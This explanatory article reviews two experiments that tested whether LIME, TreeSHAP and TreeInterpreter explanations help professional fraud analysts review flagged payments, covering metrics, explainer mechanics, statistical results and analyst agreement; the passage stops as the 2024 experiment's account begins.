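# Experiments on model explanations with professional fraud analysts

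## How flagged payments reach a human reviewer and how the review is scored

Online merchants lose money when someone pays with a stolen card and when they turn away an honest customer. Many use a machine-learning model to estimate how risky each payment is and to settle the easy cases automatically. They flag the doubtful ones for professional fraud analysts, who review each payment and decide whether it should go through.

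A risk estimate doesn't include reasons, so computer scientists have developed methods that supply some, typically by listing the payment details that raised or lowered the estimate. Two experiments, both with the same three professional analysts, have tested whether such a list makes analysts more accurate or faster. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first at Feedzai, a payments-security firm, with partners at the University of Porto, and reported it in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, reports the second, which had a design closer to everyday fraud review and reached a different conclusion. Both teams worked with the live fraud model of one large online retailer, which they do not name.

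### From checkout to review

When a customer pays this retailer by card, a random forest model estimates the risk of the payment. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which runs the payment through a chain of yes-or-no tests, and the model combines their results into one estimate. The system scales that estimate to a number between 0 and 1000, called the model score. It automatically approves payments that score below 500 and declines those that score above 617. A person decides on the payments between these thresholds, a range called the review band. In a data set of 231,362 payments from 26 September to 20 November 2019, Amarasinghe and colleagues report that 82.1% were automatically approved and 3.2% were automatically declined.

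The retailer's own rules also flag some payments for review even though their scores lie outside the band. These payments make up 6.2% of the data set. The paper does not give the share of payments in the band, but 14.7% of all payments are not decided automatically. If that figure includes the payments flagged by rule, about 8.5% fall in the band. Both experiments used only payments from the band.

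Suppose the headphones order scores 560. The analyst who opens it sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the type of browser and device, the location of the buyer's IP address, and the history of the card or user account. In the longer preprint of the second study, which Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) released under nearly the same title, the analysts describe their work as building a mental picture of the payment from these details. A delivery address far from the billing address might mean theft or a gift, and a few years of ordinary purchases on the account would make a gift more likely.

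The analyst then approves, declines or escalates the payment. Approving brings in revenue if the buyer is honest. If the buyer is a thief, the real cardholder gets the money back, and the retailer loses the headphones and pays a surcharge to the card processor. Declining stops a fraud but risks losing an honest buyer's order, and perhaps the buyer too. An escalated payment goes to a senior analyst, who researches it further or contacts the customer. This is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes time. The second experiment therefore counts every escalated payment as correctly decided and adds a 600-second penalty. The first experiment didn't include escalation, so analysts had to approve or decline every payment, even when they were unsure.

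The review band holds the payments about which the model is least certain. An explanation may accurately describe how the model arrived at a score of 560, but the payment could still be either fraudulent or legitimate. Analysts also learn less from the score here than they would elsewhere, because all the payments in the band score within 117 points of one another. The score is not a probability of fraud either, since all the payments in the second experiment scored 500 or more but only about 15% were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues concede that the band may not suit the kind of explanation they tested. A poor result there is weak evidence about explanations of confident predictions, but it matters a great deal for fraud review, because analysts review only the payments in the band and those flagged by rule.

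### Counting right and wrong decisions

Both experiments replayed past payments that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate, so they could mark each decision right or wrong. The table gives invented results for an analyst who has reviewed 100 payments, 15 of them fraudulent, and escalated none. The base rate is the share of reviewed payments that are fraudulent. The 15% here matches the actual rate in the second experiment.

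| | Analyst declines | Analyst approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Legitimate | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here the analyst correctly declines 6 fraudulent payments and approves 68 legitimate ones, for an accuracy of 74%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of fraudulent payments that the analyst declines, here 6 of 15, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the analyst declines, here 17 of 85, or 20%.

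Accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. Someone who approved all 100 payments without reading them would score 85%, eleven points better than the analyst in the table, and would catch no fraud. Accuracy also changes with the base rate, even if the analyst's skill does not. If the same analyst reviewed 50 fraudulent and 50 legitimate payments, the mix that Jesus and colleagues used, with the same recall of 40% and false positive rate of 20%, they would get 20 fraudulent and 40 legitimate payments right, and their accuracy would fall from 74% to 60%.

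Jesus and colleagues reported these three measures instead of precision, the share of declined payments that are fraudulent (6 of 23 in the table). They did this because the number of declined payments depends on the analyst's decisions and can't be known in advance. The experimenters do know how many fraudulent and legitimate payments they included, so they can calculate beforehand how large a sample each of the three measures needs.

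All of these measures count a missed fraud on a $2,000 laptop the same as one on a $20 cable. They also give equal weight to a missed fraud and a wrongly refused customer, which the retailer does not. For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy as the main measure with Percent Dollar Regret, the share of attainable revenue lost through wrong decisions. Both teams also timed the analysts, since employers judge them on speed as well as correctness.

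### Relying on the model, and relying on it too much

An analyst can score well on accuracy because she judges payments well or because she follows a good model. Researchers use "reliance" to mean the extent to which a person's decision follows the model, and they distinguish this behavior from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain the distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

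Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. For example, a fraudulent payment scores 510, close to the line for automatic approval, and the analyst is reassured by the low score and approves it even though the card's history looks odd. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when an honest order also scores 510 but the analyst distrusts the score because the buyer is using an unfamiliar device, and declines it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the model where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong.

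For convenience, these examples treat 510 as advice to approve. Inside the review band, the system gives a number but no recommendation, so counting cases of over-reliance there requires picking a cut-off first.

Agreement between analyst and model is poor evidence of reliance, because the two may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers therefore usually ask for a decision, show the model's advice, and then ask again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure based on this design, the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same design but also considers whether the first decision and the advice were right. If the first decision was right and the advice wrong, changing the decision is over-reliance and keeping it is correct self-reliance.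 If the first decision was wrong and the advice right, changing it is correct and keeping it is an error. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure like this.

In the fraud experiments, each analyst saw a given payment once, with all the information for that condition already on the screen, and made one decision. Analysts work this way in practice, but it means that nobody can observe a particular analyst changing her mind about a particular payment. The data can show only whether results differed between groups of similar payments when the analysts had more information.

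### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Of the same 22 experiments, 20 had novices as participants. How much that matters depends on what the experimenters want to claim. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a classification of evaluations that both fraud teams adopted.

In a functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, without involving other people. For a fraud model, this property might be how closely the simplified model behind an explanation reproduces the real model's scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this approach when experiments with people have already validated the type of model, when a method is still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical.

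A human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified task. In forward simulation, for example, participants might see the details of a payment and an explanation, then try to guess the model's score. Lay people can do this, so the pool of participants is larger and the experiment is cheaper. The researcher can also control the task's difficulty closely enough to study general questions, such as what sort of explanation people can absorb under time pressure.

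An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who would use it, on the task it is meant for. Here, that means fraud analysts deciding on real payments. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include experiments in which experts do a shortened or partial version of their task. Application-grounded evaluation is the most expensive approach, and they consider it the strongest evidence because it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose.

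The cheaper evaluations are useful to the extent that their results carry over to the job, and they may not. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2020 by Buçinca and colleagues, in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with an actual decision task. A fraud analyst also has no need to guess the model's score, because it is on the screen.

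### Why the analysts worked in three stages

Both experiments presented explanations alongside the payment data and the model score, so an analyst who did better with all three than with the data alone might have improved only because of the score. Jesus and colleagues therefore split the experiment into arms that add one kind of information at a time. In the data-only arm, the analyst sees the payment and its history. The score arm adds the model score, and the explanation arms add an explanation of that score produced by one of three methods, LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept this structure and added two arms with placebo explanations, which list random or irrelevant features.

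The effect of the explanation is the difference in results between an explanation arm and the score arm, so a study without a score arm cannot measure it. For example, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) found that five anaesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model's risk estimate and an explanation than with neither. The study had no arm with the estimate alone, so the explanation may have added nothing.

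The data-only arm also shows whether analysts do better with the model's output than without it. Suppose analysts decide 70% of payments correctly from the data alone, 60% when they also see the model's score, and 66% when they see the score and an explanation. A study without the data-only arm would report that explanations raised accuracy by six percentage points. It would miss that accuracy was still four points lower than with the data alone.

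Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations written by people as another baseline. A colleague's note on why a payment looks suspicious would show how much any explanation could help with the task. Neither fraud experiment included this baseline, so if the analysts gain little from an automatic explanation, the method may be poor, or explaining these payments may not help much at all.

With only three analysts, the researchers could not sensibly split them into groups with and without explanations, so every analyst worked in every arm and only the payments were randomly assigned. The stages came in a fixed order: data, then score, then explanations. Jesus and colleagues preferred this order because it let the analysts get used to each new piece of information before the next arrived. But the analysts had together reviewed hundreds of payments before they saw any explanations, so practice may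 account for some of any change in speed or accuracy between stages.

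## What LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter showed the analysts

The explanations in both experiments were short lists of features, which are inputs to the fraud model, such as the time since the card's last purchase. The model had 111 features. An explainer gives a feature a contribution, or feature attribution, that is positive if the feature raised the model's score and negative if it lowered it.

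Jesus and colleagues weren't allowed to change the retailer's model or replace it with a simpler one that people can read directly, so they needed methods that explain a finished model. LIME treats the model as a black box and uses only its scores, while TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP use the decision trees inside it.

To see how the methods differ, suppose a model is a single tree with two yes-or-no features, A (the delivery address is new) and B (the account is new). It outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Half of the training payments have A, half have B, and the two features are independent, so a quarter of the payments have both and the average output is 0.25. The payment to explain has both features, so its output is 1.

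### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes altered copies of the payment, runs each through the model, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. For the headphones order, one copy might have an older account, another a different browser, and a third several changes at once. Jesus and colleagues set the number of copies to 5,000. They also supplied a random sample of 100,000 payments from the model's training data, so that LIME had realistic information about each feature's values.

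Ribeiro and colleagues give more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each copy's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02. LIME then looks for the linear formula (a constant plus a fixed amount per feature) with the smallest weighted squared error against the model's scores. To keep the formula short, it first picks a limited number of features with the lasso, a kind of regression that drops weak ones, and then fits their amounts, which are the contributions.

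The small tree has only four possible payments. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, a copy with one feature removed has 1/2, and a copy with both removed has 1/4. The best linear formula is then −4/9, plus 2/3 if A is present and 2/3 if B is present. It gives the original payment 8/9, while the tree gives it 1. No linear formula can match the tree at all four points, because it adds the same amount for A whether or not B is present, while the tree's score rises only when both are present.

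Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the case in question may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The explanations given to the fraud analysts listed only features and their contributions, without a measure of fit. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason to worry about the fit. It reports large discrepancies between the model's predictions and LIME's approximations on a public set of card payments with many categorical features, such as card type.

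The copies are also random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty, because a second run on the same payment can draw different copies and produce different contributions. Jesus and colleagues made each explanation repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the draw, but another seed could still have given a different list. They also tested other settings, and LIME's own measure of fit improved only when they changed the number of copies.

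### TreeInterpreter

TreeInterpreter, a software package by Ando Saabas, explains a decision tree's output by following a payment through the tree. Each point in the tree corresponds to a group of training payments with a mean prediction. The payment starts at the root, where the group is the whole training set, and each yes-or-no test sends it to a smaller group with a different mean. TreeInterpreter credits the change in the mean to the feature the test used. The starting mean plus all the credits equals the tree's output. For a forest, the package averages the results over the trees.

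Suppose the small tree tests A first:

1. At the root, the mean is 0.25.
2. The payment has A. Half of the training payments with A also have B, so the mean rises to 0.50, and A gets 0.25.
3. The payment also has B, so the output is 1, and B gets the remaining 0.50.

If the tree tested B first, A would get 0.50 and B 0.25. Both trees give every payment the same output, and the two features affect it in the same way, so the unequal credit comes entirely from the order of the tests.

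The order in which a tree tests features can cause a worse error, in which a feature gets less credit even though the model depends on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a tree that predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. The tree tests fever first, so Saabas's method gives fever 20 and cough 40. A second tree adds 10 to the prediction whenever a patient has a cough, which raises the average to 25 and the prediction for a patient with both symptoms to 90. This tree tests cough first because cough is now the more informative feature, and Saabas's method gives cough 25 and fever 40.

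*Random forest interpretation* (2016), a post about the package, describes a related problem. In its example, the first test leaves the mean at 0.5 and the second determines the prediction, so the first feature gets no credit even though the prediction depends on both. Version 0.2 has an option to credit the two features jointly, but Jesus and colleagues used the default settings, which credit features one at a time.

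### TreeSHAP

SHAP contributions are Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. If you start out knowing nothing about a payment and learn its features one by one, each new feature changes the output you would expect from the model. That change can depend on the order in which you learn the features, so a feature's SHAP contribution is its average change over every possible order.

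| Order in which the features are revealed | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The first row is TreeInterpreter's output for the tree that tests A first. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in general, Saabas's method does the same calculation as SHAP but uses only the order of features along the decision path.

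With M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The algorithm finds v(S) in a tree by following the payment's own branch at each test on a known feature. At a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training payments went each way. Doing this separately for every set would be impractical, since 111 features give about 2.6 × 10³³ sets. TreeSHAP gets the same answer by going through each tree once and tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each end point. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report explaining a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features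 in 0.08 seconds. Psychoula and colleagues used a general-purpose version of SHAP that doesn't use the tree structure, and a single explanation of their random forest took between 23 and 222 seconds, depending on how many reference payments they supplied.

SHAP also avoids the fever and cough problem, because cough's credit rises from 30 to 35 when the model starts to depend on it more. Lundberg and Lee had proved in 2017 that, among methods that divide a prediction additively, only Shapley values guarantee this while also making the credits add up to the prediction and giving a missing feature no credit. In a study in the 2018 paper, 34 online workers divided the 60-point rise in risk in the first fever tree. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer. This supports the idea that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural, but the participants were not using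 the credits to make a decision.

The guarantee has limits, because SHAP's attributions depend on how it fills in the unknown features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function, but the version of TreeSHAP that weights branches by the number of training payments reaching them ranks the two features differently in each tree. That version is the default in the software that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues describe. Jesus and colleagues ran SHAP with its default settings, so the objection probably applies to the fraud explanations too.

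### The list on the screen

Jesus and colleagues put all three explainers' output in one format so that the analysts would react to an explanation's content and not its appearance. They sorted the features by the size of their contributions, ignoring the sign, and kept the top six. They replaced the model's internal feature names with plain descriptions and converted the values into convenient units, such as days instead of seconds. They used red for features that pushed the score towards fraud and green for those that pushed it away.

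For the headphones order, the list might have a red line for a delivery address first used today and a green line for an account that is 1,100 days old. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the six features and the colors in the second experiment and placed the list below the payment details.

TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter contributions add up to the prediction only when all the features are included, but the analysts saw just six and never the other 105. Dozens of small green contributions left off the list could together outweigh six red ones on it. The analyst would then see a middling score beside a list where every item pointed towards fraud, and the list would not explain the difference.

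TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP also measure contributions from a starting point, the average prediction on the training data. They therefore explain why the headphones order scored differently from an average payment, not why it scored 560 and went to a person instead of scoring 490 and going through without review. Psychoula and colleagues tried SHAP with only legitimate payments as the reference and then with only fraudulent ones, and the explanations of their random forest were among those that changed most. They found no obvious reference point for fraud detection.

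### How far the explainers disagreed

Jesus and colleagues generated all three explanations for every payment in the experiment. For each pair of explainers, they counted how many of the six features in one explanation also appeared in the other.

| | LIME | TreeSHAP | TreeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used at least once, out of 111 | 34 | 89 | 107 |
| Overlap with LIME | – | 41.0% | 23.5% |
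| Overlap with TreeSHAP | 41.0% | – | 53.0% |

TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about three of their six features on an average payment, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared one or two. These overlaps are well above chance, since two random lists of six would overlap by only about 5%. But an analyst who got TreeInterpreter's list instead of LIME's would usually have seen four or five different features for the same payment and score.

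It makes sense that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter were the closest pair, because both divide up the same changes in the trees' mean predictions. SHAP also averages over the different orders in which features can be considered, and TreeInterpreter partly does the same when it averages over a forest whose trees test features in different orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues show that the two methods would agree completely in an infinite forest of random, fully grown trees with yes-or-no features. The retailer's forest was evidently some way from meeting those conditions.

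Psychoula and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP gave similar top features in a different order. This is weak evidence of better agreement, because they compared the top ten of only 24 features for a single payment, and two random lists of ten would share about four features by chance.

LIME was also by far the most repetitive explainer. Its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's. Jesus and colleagues suspect that this is why the analysts liked LIME least. If the model depends on a feature for nearly every payment, a faithful explanation should list it each time, so repetition isn't necessarily a fault. But an analyst can't learn much from a line that appears in nine out of ten explanations, unless its value or color changes.

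Variety doesn't prove quality either, since a list of random features, like one of the placebos in the second experiment, would be more varied than any of these explanations. The overlap figures also don't show which explainer described the model best. De Lima and Pisani (2026), in *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, compared SHAP and LIME on card-fraud models and got better results from SHAP, although LIME took less time per explanation once set up.

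### What the analyst still has to work out

LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter don't use the fact that matters to the analyst, whether the buyer is the cardholder. An honest order and a fraudulent one with identical features would get the same score and the same explanation. Each method divides up whatever score the model produced, so a wrong score gets an explanation just as tidy as a correct one.

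The analyst risks counting evidence twice. Suppose she sees a score of 560, then reads a red line about the new delivery address and becomes more suspicious. The score already reflects the address. The red line shows where part of the score came from, and it should make her more suspicious only if she thinks the model gave the address too little weight.

The case for showing explanations anyway is that people have knowledge the model lacks. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Anyone who saw that explanation would have good reason to stop trusting the classifier, despite its test results.

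Fraud analysts can rarely spot a model's mistake just by seeing which features it used. A new address and a recent account are sensible things for a fraud model to consider, but it is hard to judge what they mean for a particular order. A list of features might still help by showing the analyst where to look. If the delivery address raised the most suspicion, she can check whether the order looks like a gift, which the model may be unable to recognize, though this takes time. The list also shows each feature separately, so if the model reacted to a new address combined with an expensive item, she sees two lines and has to guess that they are connected.

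## The 2021 experiment with equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments

The three analysts were most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation. Jesus and colleagues had expected that explaining a score would help analysts decide faster and more accurately, and disagree less about the same payment. The study was small, and only some of its differences were statistically significant.

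### The XAI Test procedure

The researchers named their procedure XAI Test, short for explainable AI test. Its five steps are to write down hypotheses, set up the experiment, choose the statistical tests, run the three stages (data, score, explanations) and apply the tests to the results. Choosing the tests in advance makes it harder for experimenters to pick one that favors their explainer. The procedure also calls for a questionnaire and for a set of cases that every participant reviews, to measure agreement.

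The experiment had six hypotheses. The first was that the score would improve on the data alone, and the second was that explanations would improve on the data, the score or both. The third and fourth were that the explainers would differ in their effect on decisions and in how the analysts perceived them. The last two were that explanations and the score would each increase agreement between analysts.

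### Choosing the payments and the sample sizes

The experiment used 1,300 payments from the review band, all made in November 2019, when the retailer was already running the model. Jesus and colleagues resampled the payments so that about half were fraudulent. This helps in measuring recall, because at the real fraud rate of about 15%, an arm with 200 payments would contain only 30 frauds, too few for a precise estimate. But it also gave the analysts a mix of payments that they would never see at work.

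The data-only and score arms had 200 payments each. The researchers had no earlier results from which to calculate a sample size, and they settled on 200 as a compromise between rigor and the analysts' limited time. They then used the results of these two arms to plan the third stage, for which they had to choose three numbers:

- The effect size is the smallest difference that the experiment should reliably detect. They chose 15, which for accuracy means 15 percentage points.
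- The significance level is the risk of declaring a difference when there is none. They chose 10%, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.
- Power is the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. They chose 90%.

The researchers concluded that 300 payments per explainer would be enough. Each analyst reviewed 100 of the 300 payments for each explainer, so each analyst's habits had the same weight in every explainer's results.

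For accuracies near 50%, the standard formula requires about 190 decisions per arm to detect the target gap of 15 points with these settings, and about 670 to detect a gap of 8 points. The experiment could therefore reveal a large benefit from explanations but could easily miss a moderate one.

### Accuracy and speed in the five arms

| Arm | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time |
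|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50%. The analysts with the score did barely better, declining 25% of the frauds and 20% of the legitimate payments. With the data alone, they declined 36% of the frauds and 16% of the legitimate payments.

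The explanation arms were more accurate than the score arm but less accurate than the data-only arm. Most of their gain over the score arm came from analysts refusing fewer honest customers. Their false positive rates were 7 to 10 points lower, while recall was about the same with TreeInterpreter, 2 points higher with LIME and 6 points higher with SHAP. The explanations would do little for a retailer worried mainly about missed fraud.

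Working back from the percentages to the number of decisions behind them shows that the arms had slightly different mixes of payments.

| Arm | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Accuracy with an exact 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 33 of 92 | 17 of 108 | 60.1% |
| Score | 26 of 104 | 18 of 92 | 52.7% |
| LIME | 40 of 148 | 15 of 149 | 58.5% |
| TreeInterpreter | 38 of 149 | 19 of 150 | 56.4% |
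| SHAP | 46 of 148 | 18 of 150 | 59.5% |

Frauds made up 46% of the decisions in the data-only arm and 53% in the score arm. Since the analysts approved most payments in every arm, the larger share of frauds lowered accuracy in the score arm. The last column corrects for this by averaging the share of frauds declined and the share of legitimate payments approved. This correction shrinks the gap between the data-only and score arms from 11 points to about 7, and the explainers' advantage over the score arm from 5–9 points to 4–7.

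### Which differences passed the tests

Accuracy, recall and the false positive rate all come from yes-or-no outcomes, so Jesus and colleagues compared them with chi-squared tests, which check whether counts differ by more than chance would explain. A few very slow decisions can distort a mean, so for decision times they used tests that rank all the times from shortest to longest and compare the ranks. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare several arms at once and the Mann-Whitney test to compare two.

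A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the arms did not really differ. Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one will give a low p-value by luck, so the researchers applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. At the 10% significance level, a difference counts as statistically significant if its corrected p-value is below 0.10.

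The only accuracy difference that passed the significance test was the 11-point drop from the data-only arm to the score arm (p = 0.08). An ordinary chi-squared test on the counts gives about 0.03, so the reported figure probably includes the correction. The result is still fragile, because it would fail at the usual 5% level and part of the drop came from the larger share of frauds in the score arm. With an equal mix, the gap is 7 points. An approximate test of that gap gives p = 0.08 before any correction, so it probably would not have passed.

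None of the explainers differed significantly from the score arm on accuracy, recall or the false positive rate. SHAP came closest on accuracy, with a gain of 8.7 points. That gain would have a p-value of about 0.06 without correction for multiple comparisons, but picking the best of three explainers after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. The data are compatible with explanations having a useful benefit or none.

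Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 study attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that the increase over the score arm was not significant. Jesus and colleagues also slightly overstate their own results when they conclude that analysts decided significantly better with the data alone than in the arms with model information. Only the score arm was significantly worse. The explainer arms were 2 to 6 points below the data-only arm, but none of those differences was significant.

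The results for speed are firmer. Analysts took 25% less time per payment with the score than with the data alone (p < 0.01), and each explanation arm was also significantly faster than the data-only arm. TreeInterpreter was faster than LIME (p < 0.01) and slightly faster than SHAP (p = 0.091). No explanation arm differed significantly from the score arm in time.

The paper appears to contain two errors here. Its text says analysts were slower with all three explainers than with the score alone, but its table shows them 1.6 seconds faster with TreeInterpreter. It also reports p-values of 0.0001 for LIME and 0.09 for TreeInterpreter in comparisons with the data-only arm. I would expect the reverse, because LIME's mean time was the closest to the data-only arm's and TreeInterpreter's was the furthest from it. The researchers may have swapped the two figures, although the results of a rank-based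 test need not follow the means. Either way, both differences are significant at the 10% level.

TreeInterpreter's speed advantage may not extend to other settings. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts worked with several versions of SHAP, none of which reliably improved accuracy or shortened the time spent on the most complex cases. Jesus and colleagues call decision time their most volatile measure, because a slow connection or a distraction can affect it.

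All of these tests also treat the 1,290 recorded decisions as independent, although three people made them. If one analyst temporarily performed unusually badly during the score arm, that alone could have lowered a third of the arm's results. For their own experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues added statistical models that allow for differences between the analysts.

### How often the analysts agreed

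A retailer would like a payment to get the same decision from any analyst. To measure how often analysts agreed, Jesus and colleagues gave all three some of the same payments in every arm. They calculated average agreement, the share of pairs of analysts who made the same decision. If two analysts approve the headphones order and the third declines it, one of the three pairs agrees.

Average agreement can look good for a poor reason. Two analysts who each approve 77% of payments at random, without reading them, will both approve 59% and both decline 5%, and so agree on about 65%. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

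κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the analysts chose each option. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains that negative values mean they agree less often than expected by chance.

| Arm | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous payments (inferred) |
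|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.67% | 0.41 | 13 of 20 |
| Score | 63.33% | −0.02 | 9 of 20 |
| LIME | 84.62% | 0.53 | 10 of 13 |
| TreeInterpreter | 69.23% | 0.30 | 7 of 13 |
| SHAP | 64.10% | 0.15 | 6 of 13 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the score eliminated the analysts' agreement and explanations restored some of it. Jesus and colleagues conclude that, contrary to their hypothesis, the score did not increase agreement among analysts. They consider the hypothesis about explanations partly confirmed, because LIME raised agreement above that of the data-only arm.

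The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, suggests that this conclusion is too strong. When three analysts choose between two options, either all three pairs of analysts agree or only one pair does. If all three analysts decided every shared payment, the reported percentages require at least 20 shared payments in each of the first two arms and at least 13 for each explainer. Multiples of these numbers would also fit. According to the paper, shared payments made up about 12.5% of each stage, which would be 25 in each of the first two arms and 37 or 38 per explainer. Those numbers cannot produce the reported percentages exactly, but 39 per explainer could.

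With sets this small, a few decisions can change kappa a great deal. If each explainer had 13 shared payments, TreeInterpreter's kappa of 0.30 would reflect only one more payment on which all the analysts agreed than SHAP's 0.15, and one analyst deciding that payment differently could have closed the gap. LIME's much higher kappa would reflect four more unanimous payments than SHAP had. Even with 39 shared payments per explainer, SHAP and TreeInterpreter would differ by only three unanimous payments.

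The researchers offer two reasons why kappa collapsed in the score arm: the small number of shared payments and the high proportion of approvals, 77%. Kappa is known to be sensitive to the second. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes how high chance agreement can make kappa low or even negative when observed agreement is high, and *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* found the same problem with three raters and yes-or-no judgments. But this can't explain much of the difference between the first two arms, because the analysts approved 75% of payments in the data-only arm, so chance agreement was nearly the same in both. Kappa fell because the analysts agreed less often. The difference may be as small as four payments out of 20, which can easily arise by chance.

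### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

Jesus and colleagues see a trade-off in their results. Model information makes analysts faster but less accurate than they are with the data alone. For every 100 payments in this sample, showing the score saved about 25 minutes and led to 11 more wrong decisions. The researchers suggest that the score hurt accuracy because every payment was in the band where the model is least certain. They advise testing popular explainers on the actual task before adopting them, and note that a company that cares mostly about speed might still want to show analysts the model's output.

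A trade-off between speed and accuracy fits the first two arms better than the rest. If the analysts were simply trading accuracy for speed, the fastest arm should have been the least accurate. But TreeInterpreter had the shortest mean time and was over five points more accurate than the score arm. SHAP was about one second slower than the score arm and almost nine points more accurate. These differences were not statistically significant, so they neither support nor refute the trade-off.

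The stages came in a fixed order, so practice could explain part of the time saved after the data-only stage. Practice is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy, because people usually get better at a task as they repeat it. Fatigue or impatience could have made the analysts both faster and less careful, although accuracy was higher again in the final stage.

Jesus and colleagues acknowledge that, with three analysts and limited time, their sample was too small to detect small effects. They also had no control over how difficult each payment was or how much the analysts attended to the score and the explanation. They say only large randomized trials could even out such factors. They tested only one format, the list of six features, so presenting the same attributions another way might have had a different effect.

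About half of the payments were fraudulent, but the analysts in all five arms declined no more than a quarter of the payments, so they missed most of the frauds. At work, they might have escalated some of the frauds they approved here.

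## The 2024 experiment with real fraud rates, costs and placebo explanations

In the second experiment, the model score made the analysts faster and more accurate but barely reduced the money lost through wrong decisions. Adding an explanation slowed them down again without measurable benefit, and lists of random or irrelevant features did about as well as real explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues report no evidence that the three explainers help with this job. The experiment was too small to rule out harm.

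### A setting closer to everyday review

To make the test resemble the analysts' daily work, the researchers kept the actual fraud rate of about 15% and allowed escalation. Each arm had 500 payments that the three analysts had not seen before, compared with the 200 or 300 used by Jesus and colleagues.

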